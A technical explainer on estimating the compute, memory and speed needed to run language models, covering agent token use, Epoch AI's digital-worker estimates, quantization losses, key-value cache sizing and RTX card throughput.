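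Extra experts give a model more room for knowledge without adding much arithmetic. But they all take up memory, because the next token may go to any of them. So a model's memory needs depend on its total number of parameters, while the arithmetic it does depends on how many are active for each token. Kimi K3 uses about one parameter in 27 for each token. Mistral Large 4, another open-weight model of 2026, has 1.05 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them, or one in 21.

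If we round Mistral's active parameters up to 50 billion, each token takes 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP. At 10 tokens per second, the model needs 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s. That is a thousandth of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is, more likely than not, enough to match the human brain. The model needs only about an eightieth of an RTX 4090's rated speed, so something other than arithmetic speed keeps it off a gaming card.

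Developers of the leading closed models do not publish their active parameter counts, so outsiders have to guess. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Anthropic's Mythos has perhaps 800 billion and at most 1.2 trillion, based on the memory of the chips it probably runs on. Even 1.2 trillion active parameters would require only 2.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s at 10 tokens per second, about a fortieth of Carlsmith's figure.

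### The extra cost of long inputs

The 2-FLOP rule misses one large item. In each layer, attention compares the current token with every earlier token and then mixes in information from the ones that match. Both steps multiply intermediate results by each other, not by parameters, so their cost depends on how much text has come before. Comparing two tokens takes one multiplication and one addition for each number in the lists that represent them, and mixing in the information takes the same again. If the length of those lists is the model's *width*, then:

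attention FLOP per token ≈ 4 × layers × width × number of earlier tokens

Each layer of a conventional dense model has roughly 12 × width² parameters, which take 24 × width² FLOP per token. Attention takes the same amount when the number of earlier tokens reaches six times the width. For GPT-3, with a width of 12,288, that is about 74,000 tokens. The original GPT-3 could take in only 2,048, so attention added less than 3% and people could ignore it. A small model with a width of 2,048 reaches the same point at about 12,000 tokens, or 9,000 words.

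In a mixture of experts, attention also matches the parameters' arithmetic at a shorter context, because the model has fewer active parameters for its width. Suppose a model has 50 billion active parameters, 60 layers and a width of 8,192. Each earlier token adds about 2 million FLOP to the work of processing a new one, so attention matches the parameters' 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP after about 50,000 tokens. In a 100,000-token document, the average token has 50,000 others before it, so reading the document takes 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP instead of the 10<sup>16</sup> given by the 2-FLOP rule. Each token of the reply has the whole document before it and takes three times as many FLOP as the rule gives.

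Many newer models do less of this arithmetic, for example by comparing each token with only a selection of the earlier ones (sparse attention). For these models, the formula gives an upper limit.

### From tokens to tasks

Comparing a model with a brain at 10 tokens per second flatters the model, because it treats each token as if it were worth as much as a moment of human thought. Besides the long workings that many models write, agents (models that use tools over many steps) read files and test results and go back over their own history. The comparison should therefore cover whole tasks:

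compute per task = FLOP per token × tokens per task

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the tokens that eight models used to fix 500 real software faults, with four attempts at each fault. On average, fixing a fault took an agent about 3,500 times as many tokens as answering a single question about code, and 1,200 times as many as a conversation about code. The agents' totals ran into the millions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 each used over 1.5 million more tokens per fault than GPT-5.

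If an agent uses 3.5 million tokens, these ratios imply about 1,000 tokens for the single question and 2,900 for the conversation. A hard reasoning problem falls between the conversation and the agent. *Concise-9B* (2026) tested two 9-billion-parameter models that were still improving on hard problems at 32,000 tokens. The table applies the 2-FLOP rule to a model with 50 billion active parameters and compares the result with a brain at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s.

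| Task | Tokens | FLOP | Equivalent brain time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single question about code | 1,000 | 10<sup>14</sup> | 0.1 seconds |
| Conversation about code | 2,900 | 2.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 0.3 seconds |
| Hard reasoning problem | 32,000 | 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 3 seconds |
| Fixing a software fault as an agent | 3,500,000 | 3.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 6 minutes |

Suppose the software fault would take a person half an hour. At 10 tokens per second, the person would process 18,000 tokens, so the agent uses nearly 200 times as many. This reduces the model's thousandfold advantage over the brain to about fivefold. The advantage would disappear with a somewhat larger model, or if the user ran five agents on the fault and kept the best result.

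The agent's figure is too high in one respect, though, because most of its tokens are repeats. At every step, the software that runs the agent resends the entire history to the model. If an agent works for 30 steps and adds 2,000 tokens at each, its history ends up at 60,000 tokens, but the model receives 930,000 in total. A server without a cache would use 9.3 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP to process them by the 2-FLOP rule. A server that stores its intermediate results in a key-value cache processes each token only once, which takes 6 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP plus about 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> for attention. When Bai and colleagues broke down the usage of Claude Sonnet 4.5, repeated text was the largest category at every stage of the work and made up most of the bill despite its steep discount.

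Token counts are also hard to predict. When the same model attempted the same fault repeatedly, its highest token count was typically twice its lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times. Developers' estimates of how long each fault would take were only a weak guide to token use. When Bai and colleagues asked the models to predict their own usage, the predictions were nearly always too low. Success rates rose slightly from the attempt with the fewest tokens to the next and then levelled off, while attempts with high token counts reopened and re-edited the same files more often. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that describing the task more carefully can substantially reduce token use on some tasks.

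A person learns while working, but a model's parameters stay fixed during inference, a difference that token counts don't capture. Training on a token takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter, compared with 2 for inference alone, so a model that learned continuously by training on every token would need about three times as much arithmetic.

### Epoch's digital workers

Epoch AI used tokens per task to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run in the autumn of 2025, counting only work that its models could already do. Based on reports about OpenAI's hardware, it put the chips available for inference at the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s. If these ran at 5% to 30% of their rated speed, they could do around 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP per day. At Epoch's guess of 100 to 600 billion FLOP per GPT-5 token, that is enough for between 10 and 100 trillion tokens per day. As a check, Epoch AI estimated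 that ChatGPT sent 4 billion messages per day at 4,000 tokens each, and added a quarter for customers who use the models through their own software, which gives 20 trillion tokens per day. The final calculation uses 19 trillion.

The next step is to decide how many tokens equal a day of human work. If people think at 380 words per minute for eight hours, that is about 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI would have the equivalent of 80 million digital workers. But GPT-5 may need more tokens than a person for the same job. METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete, has timed people on software tasks. On a task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and a million tokens. At that rate, an eight-hour day of human work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches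 and got a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million.

This result depends most on the number of tokens in a working day, which varies from 240,000 to 8 million, a factor of 33. The guess about GPT-5's size varies by a factor of six.

Epoch AI contrasts its estimate of 7 million digital workers with the result of an older method, which divides the available computing power by that of a human brain. If a brain needs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, OpenAI's 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP per day could run only about 100,000 brains. Epoch AI calls this roughly 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is only 70 times 100,000. Adjusting for hours worked reduces the gap to about 20 times, because the brains work around the clock and the digital workers do eight-hour days.

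By these figures, a single digital worker needs between 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s (800,000 tokens over eight hours, at 100 billion FLOP each) and 1.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s (8 million tokens over the same period, at 600 billion FLOP each). The RTX 4090's rated speed of 8.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s is within that range, though few programs get close to a card's rated speed. As far as arithmetic goes, one gaming card might therefore keep up with a person on the tasks that GPT-5 could do.

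"Worker" is a generous term, since a November 2026 study in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* tested six newer models on the institute's own work and none met its standard for an employee. A count based on arithmetic also assumes that there is enough memory. For a later estimate, summarised in *Economic impact of AI*, Epoch AI started from the supply of fast memory instead. It concluded that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones.

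### "Counting AGIs"

To estimate how many copies of the first AGI its developer could run, *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 essay, divides the developer's computing power by the amount one copy needs. It derives that computing power from the training run, assuming that training takes 100 days and that the developer can then run the AGI on the same chips or an equal number of others. A training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, about the largest that Epoch AI expected to be possible by 2030, implies 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s.

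The essay considers four human rates for the speed of one AGI, and the choice among them changes the answer by a factor of 11. Typing is the slowest, at 1.16 tokens per second. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, put a person's inner monologue at 1.66. Reading comes to 5.28. The highest, 13.33, is based on a deliberately generous estimate by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, who allowed 10 words per second for everything a person writes, says and thinks.

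The assumption about how much computing an AGI will need matters far more. The essay tries several, and these are its results for 2030, at Davidson's rate where a rate applies:

| Assumption | Number of AGIs |
|---|---|
| FLOP per token grows in proportion to training compute, starting from GPT-3 | 7,800 |
| A model 100 times GPT-4's size runs on the 102 million H100 equivalents that one company may have | 20 million |
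| Each AGI needs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, like a brain | 22 million |
| The cost per token stays at GPT-4's level | 6.1 billion |

The top row implies 2.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per token, nearly 800,000 times the bottom row's figure of about 3 × 10<sup>11</sup>. The essay calls the method in the top row its least appealing, and the record so far supports that judgement. GPT-4's training took about 67 times as much computing as GPT-3's. Yet if, as the essay supposes, GPT-4 used about a tenth of a rumoured 1.76 trillion parameters at a time, both models needed 3.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per token. Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K3 need less than that. If the guesses about Mythos are right, it needs several times more, but still far less than the top row's figure.

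The number of tokens per task has grown instead. The essay's correction for this is called *capabilities per token*. If an AGI needs ten times as many tokens as a person to do the same work, its capabilities per token are 0.1 and its effective population falls to a tenth. (The formula as printed would raise the population, but the essay's table applies the correction correctly.) The essay's values range from 1 down to 0.0001, with no measurements to choose between them. By Epoch's figures, an hour of human thought is 30,000 tokens and GPT-5 used 100,000 to a million to do the same work, so its capabilities per token were between 0.03 and 0.3.

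In a comment on the essay, Byrnes objects to counting only the developer's own chips. He expects that people all over the world would immediately run an AGI if its files reached the internet, so he would divide all the world's computing power, including consumer PCs, by his own figure of 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s.

### Exchanging size for thinking time

Compute per task is the compute per token times the number of tokens, so a developer can make the model smaller and let it write more. A dense 9-billion-parameter model can write more than five tokens with the arithmetic that a model with 50 billion active parameters uses for one. This tradeoff especially matters to owners of gaming cards, who can usually wait longer but cannot add memory to the card.

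According to *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that on many tasks a smaller model with extra computing time outperformed a larger model that answered in a single pass. *GIM* (2026) measured how much frontier models improve when users raise their thinking setting from low to high. The largest gains were about as large as the difference between two frontier models. On a standard scale for such measurements, gains of that size would raise a 50% chance of solving a problem to between 65% and 71%. The first increase in thinking helped most on spatial problems and least on constraint-satisfaction problems.

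Against a much larger model, extra thinking may close only part of the gap. *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (2026) tested how accurately models in the Qwen3 family choose software tools:

| Model | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 22.9% | 57.7% |
| 4 billion parameters | 74.6% | 86.7% |

Thinking closed two-thirds of the gap between the small model and the larger model without thinking. When both models used thinking, the larger one stayed 29 points ahead. Extra thinking time therefore helps a small model catch up most when the larger model isn't using any.

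Longer thinking also brings diminishing returns, and can reduce accuracy. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) forced models to keep thinking past the point where they would have stopped, and their accuracy rose at first and then fell. Longer solutions are less often correct, partly because harder problems take longer and go wrong more often. *Concise-9B* gives a plausible reason why a higher limit on thinking can still help. It lets long solutions finish, though much of their text may be unnecessary.

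Small models also have trouble with long reasoning. In *EPIC-Bench* (2026), a test of visual understanding, some of them repeated themselves until they ran out of space, while larger models coped better with limited space. *Rethinking Model Efficiency* (2026) compared models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters that answer questions about images. Even with long reasoning, the small models did worse than larger ones giving short answers, and they took longer. After reasoning at length, they often failed to give their answer in the required form.

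Whether thinking can replace size also depends on the task. A small model can try a mathematics problem many times if something can check the answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that thinking is most likely to replace size on such problems, and that open-ended work may favour the larger model because good attempts are hard to tell from bad ones. Long tasks are also difficult, because each step depends on the ones before. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) had Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, answer each step of a long task many times, and took the majority answer. With the same number of tokens, voting helped much less than letting the model reason step by step, and it didn't match a larger model that answered immediately.

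Thinking also can't supply a fact that the model never stored. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, a 4-billion-parameter model holds at most about a gigabyte of knowledge. It can look facts up if it has a search tool, but the results add to the text it has to process.

Comparing parameter counts also underestimates the computation needed for long reasoning, because attention takes more of it as the text grows and overtakes the arithmetic done with the parameters sooner in a small model. *Kinetics* (2025) studied models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and counted memory reads as well as arithmetic. It found that attention, not parameter count, accounts for most of the load in long reasoning, and that earlier studies had therefore significantly overestimated how effective small models are. Below a certain size, switching to a larger model was more effective than giving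 the small one more time to reason.

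## Checking whether a model fits in a card's memory

The memory check comes down to a single sum:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 + key-value cache + working space

The parameters usually take up the most memory. A model with 32 billion parameters needs 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each, 32 gigabytes at 8 bits and 16 gigabytes at 4 bits, so it won't fit on a gaming card unless it is quantized. The working space holds the software that runs the model and the results of the step in progress. Epoch AI allows about 2 gigabytes for it when working out which models fit on a gaming card.

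### How quantization works

The simplest method replaces each parameter with the nearest of a few evenly spaced values. Four bits can distinguish 16 values. The software takes a group of parameters, often 128 neighbours, finds the smallest and the largest, and divides the range between them into 15 equal steps:

step = (largest − smallest) ÷ (2<sup>bits</sup> − 1)

Four-bit quantization stores each parameter in a group as a whole number from 0 to 15. It stores the step size, or scale factor, and the starting point only once for the whole group. To recover a parameter, the chip multiplies its whole number by the step size and adds the starting point.

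Suppose the 128 parameters lie between −0.15 and 0.15. The step between the 16 values is then 0.02, and rounding moves no parameter by more than 0.01. If one parameter is 1.5 instead, the step grows to 0.11, and the other 127 are rounded to only four of the 16 values. Smaller groups limit how many parameters lose precision because of an outlier, but every group needs its own scale factor and starting point. If these take 20 bits together, they add 0.16 bits per parameter in groups of 128 and 0.63 in groups of 32.

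Software also tends to leave some parts of the model at 16 bits, so a "4-bit" file is larger than its name suggests. Epoch AI uses a typical figure of 0.54 bytes, or 4.3 bits, per parameter. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) found that 4-bit versions of several programming models were about 3.4 times smaller than the 16-bit originals, which implies 4.7 bits per parameter. For planning, 4.5 bits per parameter is reasonable.

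Two popular methods, GPTQ and AWQ, round more carefully. Both first run a few hundred sample texts through the model to see what inputs each layer receives. GPTQ then rounds a layer's parameters in steps, and after each step it adjusts the parameters it hasn't rounded yet so that the layer's output changes as little as possible. For example, if two parameters of 0.4 always multiply equal inputs and only whole numbers are available, plain rounding turns both into 0, and their combined effect falls from 0.8 to 0. GPTQ would round the first to 0, add the missing 0.4 to the second, and round the resulting 0.8 to 1. The combined effect would then be 1, an error of 0.2 instead of 0.8.

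Activation-aware weight quantization (AWQ) protects the parameters that multiply large inputs, because errors in those parameters affect the output most. It scales them up before rounding and scales their inputs down by the same factor, so the product would be unchanged without rounding. If the factor is 2 and the group's step size doesn't change, the rounding error in the product halves.

The choice of sample texts can make a large difference. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, used GPTQ to reduce Qwen3-4B to 3 bits. With Wikipedia articles as samples, the model averaged 28% on their tests. With worked solutions to maths problems, it averaged 65% and used less than half as many tokens.

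Recent chips also support 4-bit floating-point numbers. These can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign, so the values are closest together near zero, where most parameters are. In the MXFP4 format, 32 numbers share an 8-bit scale factor, which comes to 4.25 bits per number. NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses groups of 16 and a finer scale factor, for about 4.5 bits. Neither saves much memory compared with ordinary 4-bit files, but chips such as the one in the RTX 5090 can multiply the 4-bit numbers without first converting them to 16 bits.

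To use that faster arithmetic, the software must also round the intermediate results that pass between layers (activations), which often have worse outliers than the parameters. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that converting a 32-billion-parameter model's parameters, activations and cache to MXFP4 lowered its average score from 74.5 to 62.3. The same model scored 72.2 with FlatQuant, a method that evens out the numbers before rounding them to 4-bit integers. A 7-billion-parameter model in MXFP4 fell from 63.3 to 2.9. Most people who run models at home therefore quantize only the parameters, and the losses below are for that case unless stated otherwise.

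Developers can also round the parameters during training (quantization-aware training), so that the model learns to work with the rounded values. When Lian and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B at 3 bits, the model averaged 68%, compared with 65% for the best GPTQ version and 73% for the 16-bit original. The drawback is that the developer has to do the extra training once for each model.

### Losses at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits

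At 8 bits, models lose almost nothing on average. Liu and colleagues tested reasoning models on mathematics, science and programming. With the best method, no model lost a full point at 8 bits, even when its activations and cache were also quantized. The table gives their results at lower precision for a family of models that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made by training Alibaba's Qwen models on the output of its own larger model. Each change is in points and is the better of the GPTQ and AWQ results.

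| Parameters | Average score at 16 bits | Change at 4 bits | Change at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 48.7 | −1.4 | −10.7 |
| 7 billion | 63.3 | +0.6 | −4.5 |
| 14 billion | 71.9 | −1.6 | −2.8 |
| 32 billion | 74.5 | −0.8 | −3.2 |

Lian and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models. At 4 bits, four of their five methods kept Qwen3-4B within two points of its original average on reasoning tests, while plain rounding lowered the average by 11. At 3 bits, the losses ranged from 5 to 27 points. The same 3-bit versions lost only 1 to 3 points on general tests, such as common sense, so someone who checked only those would have missed most of the damage. The study used at most 100 questions per test, so a difference of a point or two means little.

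No quantization method is best for every model. Liu and colleagues found that GPTQ and AWQ worked about equally well, but in *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), AWQ reduced the performance of Google's Gemma 3 27B by around 20%, and GPTQ reduced it less. Plain rounding to 4 bits substantially reduced the performance of Qwen3-32B.

Quantized models may also produce longer reasoning. Lian and colleagues tested Qwen3 models quantized with methods better than plain rounding. The 4-bit versions generated 4% to 14% more reasoning tokens on average. At 3 bits the increase ranged from 19% to nearly 300%, and many of the extra steps repeated earlier ones. Liu and colleagues saw an increase only below 4 bits, possibly because they tested different models. Longer reasoning takes more time, and it takes more memory because every extra token adds to the cache.

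Two bits per weight are too few for most models that haven't been retrained. In *Any-Rate* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B solved 35% to 41% of primary-school maths problems at 3 bits, 25% at 2.5 bits and less than 4% at 2 bits. These methods produce several precisions from one file, so a method designed only for 2 bits might do better. But *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a steep fall in accuracy. A 1.5-billion-parameter model at 2 bits averaged 44.2% on simple reasoning tests, below the 47.5% of a 125-million-parameter model at 4 bits, which needs only a sixth of the memory.

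Training can change this limit. *ThinkBit* (2026) used quantization-aware training to produce Qwen3 models with at most 2.6 bits per parameter. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 92.2% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems of mixed difficulty, and 46.9% on the harder AIME problems. The same model compressed with a rival method scored 83.7% and 24.4%. The rival method preserved more of the models' scores outside mathematical reasoning, so this kind of training may mainly preserve the skills it includes. Some parts of a model tolerate low precision poorly. When *ThinkBit* also stored the input and output grids of two 1.7-billion-parameter versions in 2 bits, they scored only 30.0% and 25.3% on MATH-500.

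For a card with a given amount of memory, a large model at 4 bits is usually a better choice than a small one at 16 bits. Even 3 bits can be worthwhile. The 3-bit versions of two 32-billion-parameter models took about 14.5 gigabytes, as much as a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. In Liu and colleagues' tests, they scored around 17 points higher than the smaller model on programming.

### Whether heavily trained small models lose more

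Small models clearly lose more at 3 bits. Whether a long training run makes this worse is less certain. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) argues that it does, because a model trained for longer comes to depend on finer details of its parameters. It measured more than 1,500 quantized models and fitted this formula:

added loss ≈ 0.017 × D<sup>0.53</sup> ÷ (N<sup>0.23</sup> × P<sup>5.5</sup>)

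Here D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the bits per parameter. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. An added loss of 0.5 means the model gives the correct token about 60% of the probability it gave before. By this formula, going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies the added loss by nearly 5, and going from 4 to 2 multiplies it by 45. Training on ten times as many tokens multiplies the added loss by 3.4, while having ten times as many parameters only divides it by 1.7.

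The formula seems to overestimate the added loss for recent models. It predicts an increase of 0.5 for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 18 trillion tokens and run at 4 bits. Alibaba trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in the table above on about that much text, yet its test score didn't drop at 4 bits. A test score can miss some damage, because the correct token may still be the most likely one after its probability has fallen, but the two results are hard to reconcile completely.

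*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) suggests another cause, the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it as training goes on. In the paper's experiments, quantization error jumped when the learning rate fell, and models trained on 10 billion to 100 billion tokens ended up with similar errors. The 2024 formula came largely from snapshots taken during single training runs, where later snapshots had both more training and a lower learning rate, so the error it links to more training could easily have come from the lower learning rate. But *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) finds that error grows with the number of training tokens even when the model trains at low precision from the start. The amount of training probably matters somewhat, and anyone using a small model below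 4 bits should test it first.

### Long inputs and agents

Most studies of quantization use short questions, which may make it look safer than it is. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) gave five models inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and some long writing tasks. Across all of these, 8-bit versions lost less than a point on average, while 4-bit versions lost 1.8 points with AWQ, 2.7 with GPTQ and 6.9 with BNB-nf4, the default 4-bit method in some widely used software.

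Some losses were much larger than the averages. When the models had to find a particular fact in a long text, 4-bit versions did worse as the text got longer, losing up to 23 points on average at 128,000 tokens. Accuracy could fall up to five times as much in other languages as in English. On one multilingual test, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points with BNB-nf4, while Qwen2.5 72B, which is about the same size, gained 0.6. Even at 8 bits, Llama 3.1 70B lost 11 points on questions about whole novels with one method.

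An agent's final score can hide errors caused by running its model at lower precision. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models as customer-service agents that use software tools to solve a simulated customer's problem. Gemma 4 31B solved 65.4% of telecom problems at 4 bits, compared with 66.7% at 16 bits, but the share of its calls that went to tools it did not have rose from 19.5% at 16 bits to 38.3% at 4 bits. The score barely changed because the test allows ten failed calls per conversation and the agent usually recovered. When only two failures were allowed, the gap between the 4-bit and 16-bit scores grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points.

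The quantized model made its old kinds of mistake more often but almost no new kinds. The increase wasn't noticeable at 8 bits, and at 4 bits Qwen 3.6 models, which had rarely called missing tools, were about as reliable as before quantization. Jang and colleagues found significant damage of this kind in only two of ten combinations of model and task. Asking the agent to diagnose each failed call and try again largely removed the damage. The risk is therefore greatest when a model is already error-prone and its mistakes are hard to undo.

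Mehboob and colleagues also saw programming agents change their behaviour. With AWQ, the number of problems a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved without running any code fell from 17 to zero, while the number it solved after running code rose from 10 to 25. No model's accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount, but the problems were so hard that even the best model solved only 14%, so the study could easily have missed a moderate loss. The largest model's accuracy fell from 13.9% to about 11%.

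Losses have been larger in realistic work. According to *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), Dong and colleagues found that 4-bit models lost 1% to 3% on planning workflows and using tools, but 10% to 15% on real-world applications. Lian and colleagues tested tool use over several turns and found that precision mattered more below 4 bits. Qwen3-4B scored 52.1% at 16 bits, 50.9% at 4 bits and 31.4% at 3 bits.

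### The key-value cache

For every earlier token, attention needs two lists of numbers in each layer: the key, which it compares with the current token, and the value, which holds the information to mix in. The key-value cache consists of these lists. Within a layer, several attention heads make different comparisons at the same time, and each set of keys and values that the layer stores belongs to a key-value head. The cache therefore takes:

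bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head width × bytes per number

A model with 64 layers, 8 key-value heads of width 128 and 2 bytes per number needs 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes per token. The first 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. A text of 32,768 tokens, about 25,000 words, takes 8.6 gigabytes.

If this model has 32 billion parameters at 4.5 bits each, they take 18 gigabytes. The cache for the 32,768-token text brings the total to 26.6 gigabytes, and working space brings it to about 28.7. That fits on a 32-gigabyte card but not on a 24-gigabyte one. The smaller card can still run the model on texts of just under 15,000 tokens. The larger card has room for about 45,000, less than the 60,000-token history of the agent in the earlier example. Reducing the parameters to 3 bits wouldn't get the 32,768-token text onto the smaller card, because the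 parameters would still take 14.5 gigabytes and the total would be about 25.

Epoch AI estimates stricter limits for 4-bit models, about 27 billion parameters on a 24-gigabyte RTX 4090 and 40 billion on a 32-gigabyte RTX 5090. But it assumes that the cache takes about 7 gigabytes for only 8,000 tokens at 8 bits per number. The model above would need 1.1 gigabytes for the same number of tokens at the same precision. Epoch AI's figure is closer to what a model of this size would need if it stored separate keys and values for every attention head, which many recent models avoid. With the smaller cache, Epoch AI's limits would rise to about 38 and 53 billion parameters. Epoch AI also notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, so the 8,000-token assumption is too low for them.

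### Ways to shrink the cache

Sharing keys and values among attention heads saves the most memory. If the model above has 64 heads, each with its own keys and values, the cache for 32,768 tokens takes 69 gigabytes. With grouped-query attention, eight heads share each set of keys and values, so the model stores only 8 sets and the cache falls to 8.6 gigabytes. Each head still has its own queries, but they are compared against the keys its group shares.

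Another design, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, stores one short list of numbers per token in each layer and reconstructs the keys and values from it. In DeepSeek's V3 model, each list has 576 numbers, compared with the 2,048 per layer that the model above uses. A 64-layer model with lists of that length would need 2.4 gigabytes for 32,768 tokens. This design requires some extra arithmetic, but a gaming card usually has enough spare computing power to do it.

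A model can also do without full attention in most of its layers. Some layers may look back only at the last thousand or so tokens, and others may keep a running summary whose size doesn't grow with the text. If 48 of the 64 layers in the example keep only the latest 1,024 tokens, the cache takes 2.3 gigabytes, but the model has to rely on the other 16 layers for anything further back. Sparse attention doesn't necessarily save memory this way, because a later token may select any earlier one, so the card has to keep them all.

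A user can't change a downloaded model's design but can quantize its cache. At 4 bits per number, the 8.6 gigabytes in the example become a little over 2.1, and the whole model fits on a 24-gigabyte card. Liu and colleagues found that a 4-bit cache lowered scores by less than a point in their models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Quantization can do much more damage to the 7-billion-parameter model, whose keys and values contain a few enormous numbers. These outliers come from constants that the model adds at the end of the calculation. A method that quantized the finished keys and values reduced the model's average score from 63.3 to 6.3, while one that quantized them before adding the constants lowered it by only 1.7 points.

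### A model far too large for one card

At 4 bits each, Mistral Large 4's 1.05 trillion parameters take 525 gigabytes, which would need 17 cards of 32 gigabytes before any cache or working space. At a more realistic 4.5 bits, they would need 19. Quantization can't make the model fit on one card, since even at 1 bit per parameter, far below the point where ordinary methods fail, it would need five.

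To run a mixture-of-experts model at full speed, a card has to hold every expert, not only the ones in use. Counting only the active parameters can therefore make a model seem to fit when it doesn't. Mistral Large 4's 49 billion active parameters, for example, take 24.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which would fit on a 32-gigabyte card.

Another common mistake is to compare the size of the downloaded file with the card's memory and forget the cache. The 18-gigabyte model above loads on a 24-gigabyte card but runs out of memory partway through a long document. Running several agents at once takes more cache, because each has its own history. Five agents with 32,768 tokens each would need 43 gigabytes of cache, although software can reduce that if their histories begin with the same text.

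The original model's scores are also an unreliable guide to choosing a quantized version. In Lian and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B answered 76.7% of the AIME questions correctly at 16 bits. A 4-bit version made by plain rounding answered 50%, while versions made with AWQ and GPTQ answered 80% and 73.3%. There were only 30 questions, so the small differences may be due to chance. All three quantized versions would be labeled "4-bit", even though the one made by plain rounding scored much lower than the other two.

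## Predicting how fast a model will run at home

A model that fits in a card's memory may still write too slowly to be useful. Memory bandwidth sets the limit for a single user, so the highest possible speed for one stream of text is:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A 32-billion-parameter model stored at 4.5 bits per parameter takes up 18 gigabytes. An RTX 4090 reads 1,008 gigabytes per second, so it can generate at most 56 tokens per second. An RTX 5090 reads 1,792 gigabytes per second, which raises the limit to about 100. The same formula works for a phone. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a phone with 77 gigabytes per second of bandwidth a limit of 19 tokens per second for an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, which is in the range that current high-end phones reach.

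Attention also has to read the key-value cache for every new token. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems*, therefore estimate the reading like this:

bytes read per token ≈ file size × active parameters ÷ total parameters + key-value cache

If the cache for a 32,768-token text takes 8.6 gigabytes, the GPU must read 26.6 gigabytes to generate each token, and the RTX 5090's limit falls from 100 tokens per second to 67. Models with smaller caches slow down less. On an RTX 5080, the median model that Qiu and colleagues tested still ran at 92% of its starting speed after 16,384 tokens.

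### Why measured speeds are lower

Shortly after the RTX 5090 came out, the blog post *Benchmarking Nvidia RTX 5090* (nikolasent, 2025) timed two 32-billion-parameter models on three cards. Both models used a common 4-bit format that takes about 5 bits per parameter in practice, so each probably occupied about 20 gigabytes.

| Card | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Limit at 18 GB | Limit at 20 GB | Measured tokens per second |
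|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 936 | 52 | 47 | 31–32 |
| RTX 4090 | 1,008 | 56 | 50 | 37–38 |
| RTX 5090 | 1,792 | 100 | 90 | 61–63 |

The cards reached between two-thirds and three-quarters of the 20-gigabyte limit. *Fearless Concurrency on the GPU* (Elibol, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) reports about three-quarters of the limit for an RTX 5090 running a much smaller model with three programs. Kyle Hessling averaged 55 tokens per second, or 59% of the limit, on an RTX 5090 with a 19-gigabyte file, over 19 runs of programming and design work. *RTX 5090 vs RTX 4090*, a comparison by a company that rents out GPUs, gives the highest figures, 45 tokens per second for the RTX 4090 and 71 for the RTX 5090, with one of the models nikolasent used. Nikolasent had a beta driver, so later software may explain some of the difference.

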